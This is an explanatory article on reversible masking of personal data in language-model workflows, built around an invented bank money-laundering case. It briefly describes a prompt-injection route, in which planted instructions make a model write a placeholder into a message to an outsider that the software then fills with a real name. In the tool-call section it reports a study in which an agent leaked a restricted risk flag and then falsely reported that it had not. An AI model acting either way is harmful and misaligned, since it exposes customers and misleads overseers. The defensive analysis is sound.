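# Reversible Masking of Personal Data in Language Model Workflows: Re-identification Risks and Human Review

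## What is reversible masking, and whom does it protect against?

Reversible masking lets an organisation use an outside language model on documents about real people without sending the model their names. Software on the organisation's own computers replaces personal details with stand-ins before the text goes out and restores the real values when the answer returns. Lawyers, clinicians and personnel staff can use it for client and patient files, and banks can use it when a model helps draft their reports on suspected money laundering.

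Take an invented case. A bank investigator writes this note:

> Elena Marsh is treasurer of the only rowing club in a town of 8,000. In March 2026 she moved 48,250 pounds out of account 60417725 in five transfers.

The masking software changes two things before the note leaves the bank:

> [PERSON_1] is treasurer of the only rowing club in a town of 8,000. In March 2026 she moved 48,250 pounds out of account [ACCOUNT_1] in five transfers.

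From this the model drafts a paragraph for the report:

> In March 2026 [PERSON_1], treasurer of a rowing club, made five transfers from account [ACCOUNT_1]. They came to 48,250 pounds, an average of 9,650 pounds each. Their purpose is unclear, and [PERSON_1] may have had the club's authority to make them.

The software restores the real values, and the investigator reads:

> In March 2026 Elena Marsh, treasurer of a rowing club, made five transfers from account 60417725. They totalled 48,250 pounds, an average of 9,650 pounds each. Their purpose is unclear, and Elena Marsh may have had the club's authority to make them.

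[PERSON_1] and [ACCOUNT_1] are placeholders, which anyone can recognise as stand-ins for real values. The mapping table lists the real value for each placeholder. Here it has two lines, one for the name and one for the account number, and it stays inside the bank.

Some systems instead use surrogates, realistic false values such as another person's name. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, gives an example in its documentation page *Reversible data anonymization with Microsoft Presidio*, in which a man called Slim Shady loses his wallet. The library gives him a false name, the model writes a formal email announcing that "Monique Turner has recently misplaced his wallet", and the library then restores the original name. The name and pronoun don't match because the software picks a name without regard to gender. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban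 and Carroll, 2026) avoids this mismatch by drawing surrogate names from pools sorted by gender and locale.

The technique has no settled name. Beskorovainyi (2026) calls it "reversible pseudonymisation" in the title of *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Elmahallawy and colleagues write of "pseudo-anonymization", and LangChain uses "reversible anonymization". LangChain's term is close to a contradiction as privacy regulators use the words. Pseudonymised data can be traced back to a person by whoever holds some separately kept information. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes pseudonymisation in its *Pseudonymisation* as a process with one input and two outputs: the altered data, and the additional information that turns it back into the original. For the bank, these are the masked note and the mapping table.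 Anonymised data can't be traced back to a person by any means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, with or without a table. A bank that keeps a mapping table so that it can restore Elena Marsh's name has not anonymised the note for itself, though the law may treat the same text differently when an outsider holds it.

### Counting the people who fit

The account number and the full name are direct identifiers because each points to one person by itself. Everything else in the note that describes Elena Marsh is a quasi-identifier, a detail that identifies someone only in combination with others. In *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) give gender, employer, city of residence, personal acquaintances and places visited as examples, and note that the possible kinds are unlimited. This is a problem for masking software, which usually looks for a list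 of kinds. The masked note still contains her office, her club, the size of her town, the month, the amount and the word "she".

Counting the people who fit these details shows how much they reveal. The town has 8,000 residents. If 60 of them belong to the rowing club, knowing that she is a member narrows the search to 60 people. The club has one treasurer, so knowing her role narrows it to one. The software has hidden her name, but someone who knows the town can find her just as easily. The word "only" matters because a town with two rowing clubs would have two treasurers.

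None of these facts is unusual alone, but in combination they can single someone out. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for public consultation. Many people on a street wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit has a dog. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes a long-running disagreement over how many Americans have a unique combination of five-digit postcode, sex and full date of birth. Latanya Sweeney put the share at 87 per cent in 2000. Philippe Golle later repeated the calculation with newer census data, got 63 per cent, and could not explain the difference. Even on Golle's figure, these three facts single out most Americans.

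Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, use this sort of counting to test masking tools. They generate texts about invented people whose traits follow real US census records, run a tool over each text, and have a language model guess the traits from what is left. If the model recovers a direct identifier, the person counts as re-identified, meaning that an attacker could work out who the text is about. If it recovers only quasi-identifiers, the researchers estimate how many people in the United States share them, and count the person as re-identified if the estimate is below five.

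They count people because recall, the usual score for such tools, can mislead. Recall is the share of the personal details in a text that the software finds, and it weights every detail equally. A tool can score well by hiding that someone is a woman from California and still miss the rare job or small town that identifies her. In the Marsh note, the software found both direct identifiers, so its recall on those was perfect, but still only one person fit the description.

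The note never names the town, however, so a reader who doesn't know where the bank's customer lives has to consider every town of about 8,000 people with a single rowing club, and each adds one candidate. This protects her a little. If there were four such towns, she would still fall below the threshold that Krčo and colleagues use, and clubs often publish the names of their officers. A reader who knows which branch sent the note may not need to search at all. Rijo describes a similar problem in medicine, in which a rural clinic can remove all 18 kinds of detail listed in the US health privacy rule and a patient with the only local case of a rare condition will remain identifiable.

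### Who sees which version

How exposed Elena Marsh is therefore depends on who is reading, and several parties may hold some version of the text.

| Party | Version of the text | What else the party has | Is masking meant to stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The masked note and the masked answer | Other messages from the same bank; no mapping table | Yes |
| Outside evaluator or feedback vendor | Drafts, corrections and ratings | Material from other cases; no mapping table | Yes, if the bank masks the text again before sending it |
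| Employee with access to the mapping table | Every version | The mapping table | No |
| Stranger with a leaked log | Usually masked text | A search engine, and perhaps local knowledge | In part: it hides the name and account number |

Most research on reversible masking is about protecting personal data from the model provider. In *A General Pseudonymization Framework for Cloud-Based LLMs*, Hou, Shang and colleagues (2025) are concerned that a cloud service transmits and stores whatever its users type. Elmahallawy and colleagues assume that the provider runs the model correctly but may inspect, log, keep and analyse what passes through, compare sessions, and bring in outside information. They also assume that it knows how the masking software works, but has neither the secret keys nor the mapping table and cannot break into the user's computer.

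They promise that this provider cannot work back from a surrogate to the original value. The promise covers only details the software detects, and they state that it does not extend to inference from context. So it covers "Elena Marsh" but not "the only rowing club in a town of 8,000". The model's draft happened to shorten that phrase to "a rowing club", but the provider still has the full phrase from the note.

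A large AI company probably has no interest in looking up the treasurer of a rowing club, but the EDPB advises against relying on that. Motives are hard to demonstrate and can change, and a person can be identified through accident or carelessness.

The feedback vendor gets less attention. Elmahallawy and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both describe only a user and a provider. A bank may also have a feedback channel, meaning any route by which drafts, corrections or ratings leave the investigating team so that someone can evaluate or improve the system. Like the provider, the vendor who receives this material should get masked text without the table. But the investigator has read and perhaps rewritten the text with the real names in it, so keeping those names from the vendor depends on a second round of masking, applied to wording that the software has not processed before.

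Reversible masking does not hide real names from employees who can open the mapping table, because the system exists to let some of them read those names. It can still hide the names from their colleagues. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) describes a company whose app gives medical advice. Its quality-control staff check the advice using only masked records. When a patient needs a warning, they pass the patient's stand-in and the message to another team, which has the full records and can contact the patient.

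Masking does not protect against people who hold the mapping table, including an outsider who has stolen it. The ICO rates theft of the key or the mapping table as the attack with the greatest impact, since it reverses the masking of every record at once. It recommends encryption, strict access rules, logs of access requests, and storage apart from the masked data. The LangChain page, however, shows developers how to save the whole table to an ordinary text file with one command. Elmahallawy and colleagues avoid long storage by erasing their table when a session ends. That suits a single conversation better than an investigation that lasts weeks, in which staff may need to restore an old draft.

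The stranger with a leaked log is the hardest case to place in the table's last column. If the provider's or the vendor's records leak, masking should make them less harmful, and it does keep Elena Marsh's account number from criminals. But the EDPB counts a simple web search among the means by which someone might identify a person, and it lists journalists, cybercriminals, colleagues and neighbours among those who might do so. Neighbours seldom get hold of a bank's data, but one who belonged to the rowing club could identify Marsh without a web search.

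The organisation has to decide which of these people its masking must protect against. The EDPB calls the result the "pseudonymisation domain". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that an organisation chooses the groups that must be unable to link the data to a person, from known colleagues to outsiders with no right to the data. A bank that includes only the model provider's routine operations may need only placeholders for names and numbers. If it includes anyone who can search the web, it also has to deal with indirect clues such as the rowing club.

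### Why the details stay in

Deleting personal details outright would remove the need for a mapping table, and so the risk of the table being stolen. This would be enough for some tasks. For example, a model can correct the grammar of a note without information about whom it concerns, or even how many people it mentions.

A report on suspected money laundering is harder. Suppose the club's chair had countersigned two of the five transfers. If both names were blacked out, the model could not tell whether the person who made the transfers had also countersigned two of them. With the placeholders [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2], it can keep the two people apart through several pages. The investigator then has to check the draft against the bank's records, which list transfers under real names and account numbers. If the draft had blanks instead, the investigator would have to work out who did what,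 with a fair chance of attributing a transfer to the wrong person.

Another way to avoid the problem is to send nothing out and run a smaller model in-house. Results from Hou and colleagues give some idea of how this compares with masking. On a standard question-answering test, a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 79.1 out of 100 on the original texts and 76.6 after software replaced the names of people, places and organisations with others. A model from the same family with 1.5 billion parameters scored 58.6 on the original texts. Both models were modest even in 2025, so these results are better evidence of the small effect of swapping names than of what in-house models can do today.

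Quasi-identifiers are harder to do without than names, because the details that single out Elena Marsh are also the reason for the report. A treasurer controls other people's money. Without "treasurer" and "rowing club", the report describes only a customer who moved 48,250 pounds in five transfers, which could be the deposit on a house. The bank could instead write "an officer of a sports club", which fits far more people, and restore the exact role for the investigator afterwards. But someone would first have to notice that the phrase needed changing, because software that looks for names and account numbers will miss it.

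## How is text masked and restored around a model call?

A masking program detects personal data, replaces it, stores the mapping, calls the model and then restores the original data. Detection matters most, because any name the program misses goes to the provider as the investigator typed it.

### Finding the details

The simplest detectors are pattern rules, such as "eight digits in a row". That rule finds Elena Marsh's account number, 60417725, every time, but it also flags any case reference of the same length. Some numbers contain a check digit, which computers use to spot typing errors. Testing that digit reduces false alarms. Jathanna (2026), in *SurrogateShield*, notes that a random nine-digit number has about a one in ten chance of passing the check for American bank codes.

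Names follow no pattern, so Jathanna's program scored zero on people's names when it used patterns alone. Adding a named-entity tagger, a small model that labels the words forming the name of a person, place or organisation, raised the score to 97 per cent. A tagger uses nearby words to distinguish the surname Marsh from a marsh. But general taggers learn mostly from texts such as news articles, and *PIIBench* (2026) reports that they scored zero on account numbers and card numbers. Many programs therefore combine patterns with a tagger, including Presidio, a free Microsoft toolkit that researchers often use as a point of comparison.

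An organisation can also run a language model on its own computers and instruct it to replace the personal details. Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026), in *Anonymous-by-Construction*, tried this on customer-service conversations. Two local models hid 99 per cent of the details, compared with 56 per cent for Presidio and 65 per cent for a Google service. It helped that the models were instructed to replace every number, including dates, but the researchers did not count how many harmless words this changed. Under the same instructions, a model would replace the 48,250 pounds and March 2026 in the Marsh note as well as her name.

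OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a language model converted into a tagger that is small enough to run on a laptop. It labels eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, dates and account numbers. In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports recall of 0.98 on a large set of synthetic texts but only about 0.80 on synthetic legal questions and medical consultations. Further training on a tenth of the available legal and medical examples raised recall on those texts to 0.96.

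The filter relies heavily on surrounding text. It found 86 per cent of values that came just after a phrase such as "my home landline number", and 58 per cent of values that stood alone. This matters to a bank, whose records contain long columns of bare numbers. OpenAI also warns that the filter can miss initials and uncommon names, and advises organisations to keep human review in sensitive fields such as finance.

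Outside tests gave lower scores. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured recall of 0.63 on the small test set that comes with the filter. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a rival tagger, scored the filter at 0.64 to 0.67 on legal and medical text.

Two other studies show that basic tools can do poorly on hard material. *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking* (Acharya and Shrestha, 2025) tested simple patterns and a stock tagger on texts full of personal details. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering 25 languages and 51 kinds of personal detail.

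| Detector | Text | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | Dense synthetic texts (Acharya and Shrestha) | 0.13 |
| Stock tagger (spaCy) | Dense synthetic texts (Acharya and Shrestha) | 0.06 |
| Presidio | Short synthetic chatbot queries (Jathanna) | 0.93 |
| Presidio | Customer-service conversations (Albanese and colleagues) | 0.56 |
| Presidio | Details written in full, 25 languages (Vats and colleagues) | 0.23 |
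| GLiNER2-PII tagger | Legal and medical text (*GLiNER2-PII*) | 0.72 and 0.68 |
| Privacy Filter | Large synthetic benchmark (OpenAI) | 0.98 |
| Privacy Filter | Legal and medical text (OpenAI) | 0.80 |
| Local language models | Customer-service conversations (Albanese and colleagues) | 0.99 |

Presidio's recall ranges from 0.23 to 0.93 partly because the tests cover different kinds of detail. Jathanna's figure covers only the 11 kinds that Presidio supports, while Albanese and colleagues include usernames and order numbers, and Vats and colleagues include religion and job title. A supplier's recall figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a bank's case notes.

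Case notes also contain shortened forms, such as "E. Marsh" or the last four digits of an account. Vats and colleagues measured recall on details like these at 0.02 for Presidio and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large commercial language model. But a bank that used an outside provider's model to detect personal data would be sending that provider the unmasked text it wanted to protect.

### From one detail to a whole file

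A recall of 0.98 sounds nearly perfect. Suppose, though, that the full file on Elena Marsh mentions personal details 40 times, and that the detector has a 98 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times:

0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

More than half of such files would still contain at least one real detail when they left the bank. At the recall of 0.80 that OpenAI measured on legal and medical text, only about one file in 10,000 would contain none. For 95 per cent of files to contain none, the bank would need a recall of about 0.9987.

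Real errors are not independent. A detector that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again, so misses tend to cluster in fewer files, and more files are fully masked than the formula predicts. The formula still gives a fair sense of scale. Beskorovainyi ran masking tools on 1,000 synthetic documents in each of two languages, with about 30 personal details per document in Russian and 26 in British English. The best existing tools left at least one whole value visible in 61 per cent of the Russian documents and 58 per cent of the English ones. If misses were independent, tools that hide about 97 per cent of details would produce these results.

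Beskorovainyi's own program, which combines two of those tools, did so in at most 0.3 per cent of documents. However, Beskorovainyi had refined it on earlier documents from the same generator and did not test it on real documents.

If the program masks a person's name in 39 places but leaves "Ms Marsh" in one, a reader may be able to work out who [PERSON_1] is in the other 39.

A bank could respond by masking anything that looks remotely personal, but that would also mask details that don't need it. *ReCoPII* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of two account numbers in a Korean financial document: an employee's payroll account, which the software should mask, and the company's own settlement account, which it can leave. A detector that goes by type alone masks both. Lee trained a system to tell such cases apart, and the best versions wrongly masked about 5 per cent of the details that could stay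 and missed about 4 per cent of those that needed masking.

### Choosing a stand-in

Once the software has found a detail, it can replace it in several ways.

| Stand-in | Example | What the model can still do | How the real value comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | [PERSON_1] | Keep people apart, without the hints about gender or origin that a name gives | Mapping table |
| Surrogate | Carol Finch | Write natural prose, with the right pronouns if the false name fits | Mapping table |
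| Generalisation | "an officer of a sports club" | Reason about a broad role, but not about the powers of a treasurer | Mapping table, if the model repeats the phrase |
| Format-preserving encryption | 39180462 | Recognise an account number, and notice when it recurs | Secret key |

Placeholders need numbers to distinguish the people whose names they replace. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter shows an email from Maya Chen to someone called Jordan, in which the filter replaces both names with [PRIVATE_PERSON]. A model can't tell sender from recipient by these labels, and no program could restore the names from the labels alone. An organisation that wants reversible masking has to add the numbers itself.

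Format-preserving encryption uses a key to replace a value with another in the same format. It turns 60417725 into another eight-digit number, whereas ordinary encryption would turn it into a string of gibberish. Anyone with the key can reverse the encryption, so the software doesn't have to store a table entry for each number.

Dates are harder to mask. As Elmahallawy and colleagues point out, only 73,049 of the 100 million eight-digit strings are dates between 1900 and 2099. Scrambling the digits would nearly always produce an invalid date, such as the 71st of a month. Their program instead numbers the valid dates, encrypts the original date's number, and looks up the date at the new position.

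The result is always a real date, but related dates can end up far apart. Elena Marsh's five transfers in one month could land in five different decades, and the model would lose the pattern that caught the bank's attention. Elmahallawy and colleagues offer an alternative that moves every date in a document by the same secret number of days. This keeps the order of events and the gaps between them. The software can also restore dates that the model calculates, such as a deadline 30 days after the last transfer, by shifting them back with the rest.

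These systems have no such fix for amounts. If the software replaced each of the five transfer amounts with an unrelated figure, the model would average the false figures. That average would match nothing in the mapping table, so the investigator would receive a wrong number in an otherwise correct report.

### How long a mapping lasts

The bank also has to decide how long [PERSON_1] will stand for Elena Marsh. If the software creates a new mapping for every call, she might be [PERSON_1] in one message and [PERSON_2] in the next. This gives the provider the least information for linking calls, but the model can't follow a conversation unless the software masks the earlier messages again under the new mapping.

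Elmahallawy and colleagues derive a fresh key for each session, so a name keeps the same surrogate throughout one conversation and usually gets a different one in the next. Jathanna's program instead saves an encrypted mapping table for each conversation, so it also suits longer investigations.

Chat programs usually send the whole conversation back to the model with each new message. If the program has restored Elena Marsh's name in the first answer, the provider receives her name when that answer is sent back. Jathanna's program prevents this easily overlooked leak by keeping two histories, one with real names for the user's screen and one with surrogates for the model.

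The broadest option is a single mapping for the whole organisation. LangChain's software can work this way if developers save the mapping and reload it. In the library's example, John Doe becomes William Bowman and keeps that name in a later text. A bank could then compare masked reports from different teams, but the model provider could also link every message about the same person.

### What the model loses

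Masking takes information away from the model, so its answers may get worse. Hou and colleagues found a small loss on most of their other tests, as they had on question answering. With the best masking method for each task, the model kept over 95 per cent of its original score on logical inference and two of three summarisation tests, but only about 85 per cent on translation from German. For question answering, swapping only the names worked better than having a small model rewrite the whole text around the new ones. But their best detector removed only 65.7 per cent of the names it should have, leaving many of the originals in the text, so thorough masking might lower scores further.

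Albanese and colleagues asked a model the same questions about 50 conversations before and after masking, then restored the real values and compared the answers. Where the correct answer involved a personal detail, 96 per cent of answers matched when the better of the local models had supplied surrogates. With a tool that deletes any word to which a language model assigns a low probability, 26 per cent matched, and the tool removed much more than names. When it replaced those words instead of deleting them, the figure rose to 75 per cent.

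*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that reversible stand-ins did better than deletion and generalisation, and attributes this to the stand-ins keeping one person distinct from another. The more capable models lost the most performance in that study, so results from small models may understate the loss for stronger ones. Telling the models that the text had been masked made no discernible difference.

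The loss is probably small for Elena Marsh's report. When a text names a famous politician or a large city, a model can use what it learned about them in training, but it's unlikely to have learned anything about the treasurer of a small rowing club.

### Putting the values back

The software restores an answer by searching it for stand-ins and replacing them with the original text. This nearly always works with English placeholders. Beskorovainyi had two small local models write summaries and letters from masked documents. Across 760 answers per language, the program restored at least 99 per cent of the English placeholders. An earlier version failed whenever a model dropped a bracket.

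In Russian, the program restored only 94.6 per cent of the name placeholders. Russian names change their endings depending on their role in the sentence, and the program often produced the wrong form of a surname.

These figures can miss names restored in the wrong place, because Beskorovainyi counts a value as restored if it appears anywhere in the finished text. Suppose the model confuses [PERSON_1] with [PERSON_2] when stating who countersigned the transfers. The software would then name Elena Marsh instead of the club's chair, and the test would count this as a success.

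Surrogates are harder to restore because models treat them as ordinary names and may shorten or misspell them. LangChain gives the example of "John F. Kennedy" coming back as "John Kennedy". The software can allow approximate matches, but this creates other errors. In Jathanna's example, the surrogate is "Ashley Wise". If the program searches for "Ashley" alone, in case the model has used only the first name, it may also rewrite "Ashley County". The program therefore searches for the full name first and tries the separate parts only if the full name never appears.

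A surrogate can also match a real person's name. Suppose the software replaces "Elena Marsh" with "Carol Finch", which is also the name of the club's chair. If the detector misses the chair's name, the model receives text that seems to describe one woman instead of two, and the software then changes every "Carol Finch" in the answer to "Elena Marsh". Even if the file doesn't mention a real Carol Finch, a leaked draft could cast suspicion on a stranger with that name. Placeholders avoid both problems.

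Models also sometimes invent placeholders, such as a [PERSON_3] in a case with two people. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes software that restores a placeholder only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further checks, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In a report on suspected crime, leaving a stray [PERSON_3] is better than inserting the wrong person's name, because an investigator will notice the placeholder but may not notice the wrong name.

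### When the answer is an action

So far the restored text has gone to an investigator who is allowed to see the real names. But models increasingly write tool calls, which are requests that other software carries out, such as a web search, a database lookup or an email. If the masking software restores the real values in a tool call, they go wherever the request goes.

Suppose the model writes a web search for "[PERSON_1] rowing club treasurer" to find background on the case. If the software automatically restores the name, the search company receives a query for Elena Marsh and learns that someone at the bank is looking into her. An outgoing email is worse, because it could reach Marsh herself. The software only matches placeholders with values and has no information about who may receive them. Someone could also exploit this by planting instructions in a document the model reads, so that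 the model writes a placeholder into a message to an outsider and the bank's software fills in the name.

Models can't be relied on to leave out unnecessary details. *ArguShield* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools, on 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. The agents often completed their tasks but put private values into tool calls that did not need them. Telling the agents to be careful reduced this, but they then completed far fewer tasks.

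In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent handling a refund identified an internal risk flag on the customer as information only a supervisor should see, but it disclosed the flag to the customer and then reported that it had not.

The check on a tool call has to come after the software knows which real values it would insert and before the call runs. Checking the model's text before restoration doesn't solve the problem, because the call then contains only placeholders and looks harmless. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that intercepts a tool call before it runs and removes personal details that the tool doesn't need. ArguShield's software decides for each value whether to release it, withhold it or ask the user. In the Marsh case, a lookup in the bank's own records needs her real account number, but a web search about how rowing clubs handle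 their money doesn't need her name.

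## What can leak when investigators unmask a text and it is masked again?

A check on tool calls can keep Elena Marsh's name out of searches and emails that don't need it. The investigator has to see her name, because the bank must know whom it is reporting. After the software restores the name, it has to mask the text again before any copy leaves the bank for feedback.

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works this way. The system drafts suspicious activity reports, which US banks must normally file within 30 days of detecting signs of crimes such as money laundering. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, estimates that the final stages of preparing a report take between 25 minutes and more than five hours.

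The system splits the work among AI agents. One works out which kinds of crime a case might involve, and others look for particular warning signs, such as a sudden run of payments. Further agents search the news, write the draft and check it, and an investigator then edits the result. A privacy layer, built around a named-entity tagger, handles the personal details in four steps:

1. It masks the case data before outside language models receive it.
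2. It keeps the data masked while the agents look for warning signs.
3. It restores the real values for the draft that investigators read.
4. It re-masks the text before sending it to "external feedback systems or review interfaces".

In the Marsh case, the agents would work with [PERSON_1], the investigator would read "Elena Marsh", and the outside feedback system would receive [PERSON_1] again.

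Naik and colleagues do not make clear which reviewers see real names. Investigators also review drafts, in a secure editing interface where they need the names. The "review interfaces" that receive re-masked text could be used by quality checkers elsewhere in the bank, by an outside company, or by both. A bank that copied the design would have to decide which of these reviewers see real names.

It is also unclear whether the model that writes the draft receives the real names. The privacy layer unmasks the data "before incorporation into the narrative drafts". Software might insert the names into a finished draft, as in the Marsh example, or the drafting agent might receive them and use them as it writes. In the second case, if the agent runs on an outside model, the provider gets all the names that the earlier masking had kept from it.

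Six investigators from a large financial technology company rated the drafts on a scale of 1 to 5, giving average scores of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues convert these scores to percentages and conclude that the drafts were 70 per cent complete and saved around 61 per cent of investigators' time. But the 61 per cent is based on the investigators' opinions, and the paper reports no measured times. A rating of 3.06 is barely above the middle of the scale, and the same conversion would turn even the lowest rating, 1, into a saving of 20 per cent.

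Even less evidence supports the privacy layer. Naik and colleagues call its masking "high-precision" but do not report its recall or any attempt to re-identify people from the masked text. Precision is the share of masked items that were personal details, so even a perfect score would not show how many names the software missed.

### What the investigator adds

Suppose the investigator calls the local branch and then rewrites the draft:

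> In March 2026 Elena Marsh, treasurer of Thornmere Rowing Club, made five transfers totalling 48,250 pounds from account 60417725. Ms Marsh told the branch that the money was for a new boathouse, but the builder, Owen Pryce, has received nothing from the account ending 7725.

This is a better report, because US rules require the narrative to explain who did what, when, where and how, but it is also much easier to trace. The original note did not name the town, but clubs often take the name of their town, and once the investigator types "Thornmere" there is only one town to consider.

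The edit also adds the name of Owen Pryce, whom nobody suspects of anything and who was not named in the original note. The boathouse is a subtler problem because there is no reason for masking software to treat it as personal, yet many people in Thornmere would know which club was planning one.

### Lookup or fresh detection

The software can re-mask this text in two ways. It can search for each real value in the mapping table and put the placeholder back, or it can run the detector over the whole text again. Naik and colleagues don't specify which their system does. Lookup would produce this:

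> In March 2026 [PERSON_1], treasurer of Thornmere Rowing Club, made five transfers totalling 48,250 pounds from account [ACCOUNT_1]. Ms Marsh told the branch that the money was for a new boathouse, but the builder, Owen Pryce, has received nothing from the account ending 7725.

Lookup finds every exact copy of a known value, so it gives Elena Marsh the same placeholder as before. But it misses the club and the builder because the table has no entry for them, and it misses "Ms Marsh" and "7725" because neither matches the full value in the table.

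The bank could also have the software search for "Marsh" alone, but the software might then replace the last word of "a boathouse beside a marsh" with [PERSON_1].

Running detection again on the edited text can find new names, but it may miss some that were masked before. A detector that relies on the surrounding words could catch a name in the model's draft and miss it once the investigator has rewritten the sentence. It may also miss shortened forms such as "7725".

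| Detail in the edited text | Does lookup find it? | Does fresh detection find it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Elena Marsh" | Yes | Usually |
| "Ms Marsh" | No | Often, though it may number her as a new person |
| "Owen Pryce" | No | Usually |
| "Thornmere Rowing Club" | No | Only if it looks for organisations |
| "account ending 7725" | No | Often not |
| A name that the detector missed at the start | No | Probably not |
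| "a new boathouse" | No | No |

Running the lookup first and then the detector would catch more than either does alone, though it would still leave the boathouse.

### Why masking twice is not a double check

Masking a text twice would be a double safeguard if the detector ran twice without any unmasking in between. In the earlier example, Elena Marsh's file has 40 personal details and the detector has a recall of 0.98. A detail would get through only if both passes missed it, which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 if their errors are independent. About 98 per cent of such files would then contain no real details.

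Unmasking undoes the first pass. Re-masking starts from a text with all 40 real details in it, so fresh detection gives the feedback vendor's copy the same 0.45 chance of being clean as the model provider's copy. The chance that both copies are clean depends on whether the two passes make the same mistakes:

- Independent mistakes: 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20
- Identical mistakes: 0.45

Independent errors do harm here because each pass can leak details that the other would have caught, whereas they help when one pass checks the other. The true figure is probably nearer 0.45 than 0.20, since the same software tends to miss the same unusual names. With lookup, a name the detector missed in the first pass will always get through again, because it never entered the table.

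The investigator's additions can expose more personal data in the vendor's copy. If the edit introduces three new names, masking by lookup leaves all three in place, while a detector with a recall of 0.98 catches all three about 94 per cent of the time.

### Two masked versions side by side

Sometimes one company holds both the model's draft and the investigator's correction. The model provider may also collect the feedback, or a vendor may ask for both texts to see what the model got wrong.

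The model's masked draft and the corrected, re-masked version describe the same events in much the same order, so anyone who has both can match their sentences. The draft has "[PERSON_1], treasurer of a rowing club", for example, and the corrected version names the club. The matching sentences show which placeholders refer to the same person, even if the software numbers people differently the second time. If the software misses one "Ms Marsh" when it re-masks the text, a reader can also identify her in the first draft, however well that was masked, and in every other message they can link to the same placeholder.

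Some programs choose new surrogates for each session, which can also expose real names that the software missed. Such names are normally hard to spot among the false ones. But if Elena Marsh is "Carol Finch" in one version and "Dana Holt" in the other, a reader who has both versions can tell that those names are false. A name that stays the same in both is probably real.

Comparing the two versions can also expose dates. Suppose the software shifts every date in the first version by the same secret number of days, so that a transfer appears to fall on 9 June 2031. If the re-masked text shows the real date, 2 March 2026, a reader can subtract to find the shift and recover every other date in the file.

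### Names that come back by other routes

The restored names can also leave the bank in later prompts, without passing through the feedback vendor. Co-Investigator AI stores past reports and their outcomes, and its agents consult them to keep new reports consistent with old ones. Filed reports contain real names. If the bank investigates the treasurer of a bowls club a year later and the drafting agent retrieves the Marsh report as an example, Elena Marsh's name enters a prompt about someone else. The mapping table for the bowls club case has no entry for her, so only running detection again on the retrieved text could catch her name.

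Storing past reports in masked form would avoid this, but the old and new cases would then both have a [PERSON_1]. If the model borrowed a sentence about [PERSON_1] from the old report, the software would fill in the name of the bowls club's treasurer, and the bank could accuse the treasurer of something Elena Marsh had done. Naik and colleagues don't state which form their system stores. The system also captures investigators' edits and uses them in later drafts, so a correction such as "Thornmere has only one rowing club" might appear in prompts long after the case has closed.

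News searches are harder to protect than most tool calls, because a search for "[PERSON_1]" would find nothing about Elena Marsh. The search agent in Co-Investigator AI reaches news feeds and sanctions lists through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to external tools and data. To search them, the bank has to send her real name to outside services, even though it must avoid tipping her off.

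The results then add more personal details. An article in a local newspaper might give her age, her street and a quotation from her. The software has to mask all of this before the article goes to an outside model. Hiding the names may not be enough, because anyone who sees a sentence from the article can paste it into a search engine and find the original.

Another agent checks the names, amounts and dates in the draft against the original customer records. Code running inside the bank can do this without exposing the data to anyone outside, and Naik and colleagues use fixed rules to find some mismatches. But the same agent also uses language models to judge whether the draft makes sense, and Naik and colleagues don't explain whether those models receive real names. An outside model could compare masked copies of the draft and the records if both used the same mapping table. It could then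 detect that a transfer belonged to [PERSON_2] instead of [PERSON_1], but not that the investigator had typed "Elena March".

Test data can leak names too. Before putting the system into use, its developers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, help score drafts against reports that investigators had written, including on whether each draft identified the right subject. Naik and colleagues don't state whether anyone masked the investigators' reports first. A bank could easily overlook such a test because it takes place before the system handles live cases, but the reports may be about real customers.

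### Messages between agents

A check on the final text would also miss what the agents pass to one another. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured this with 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, including checks for money laundering. Each task came with a file of private details, typically 29, of which the agents needed about three. The researchers counted a leak when an agent passed on any of the others. They ran the tasks on five language models, both with a single agent and with a pair in which one delegated work to the other.

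| Where the unneeded detail appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, one agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Shared memory, two agents | 46.7% |
| Messages between two agents | 68.8% |

The pairs of agents leaked less in their final answers than the single agents did, but far more in their messages and shared memory. In 41.7 per cent of the paired runs (44.9 per cent in finance), the final answer was clean but the messages or shared memory contained a leak. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7 per cent as the share of violations that a check on final answers would miss, but it is a share of all paired runs. Such a check would miss about 60 per cent of the paired runs that had a leak.

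Messages between the agents leaked about as often without an attack (69.3 per cent of runs) as with the strongest attacks (66.3 per cent). The agents tended to hand over the whole case file when the recipient needed only a small part of it.

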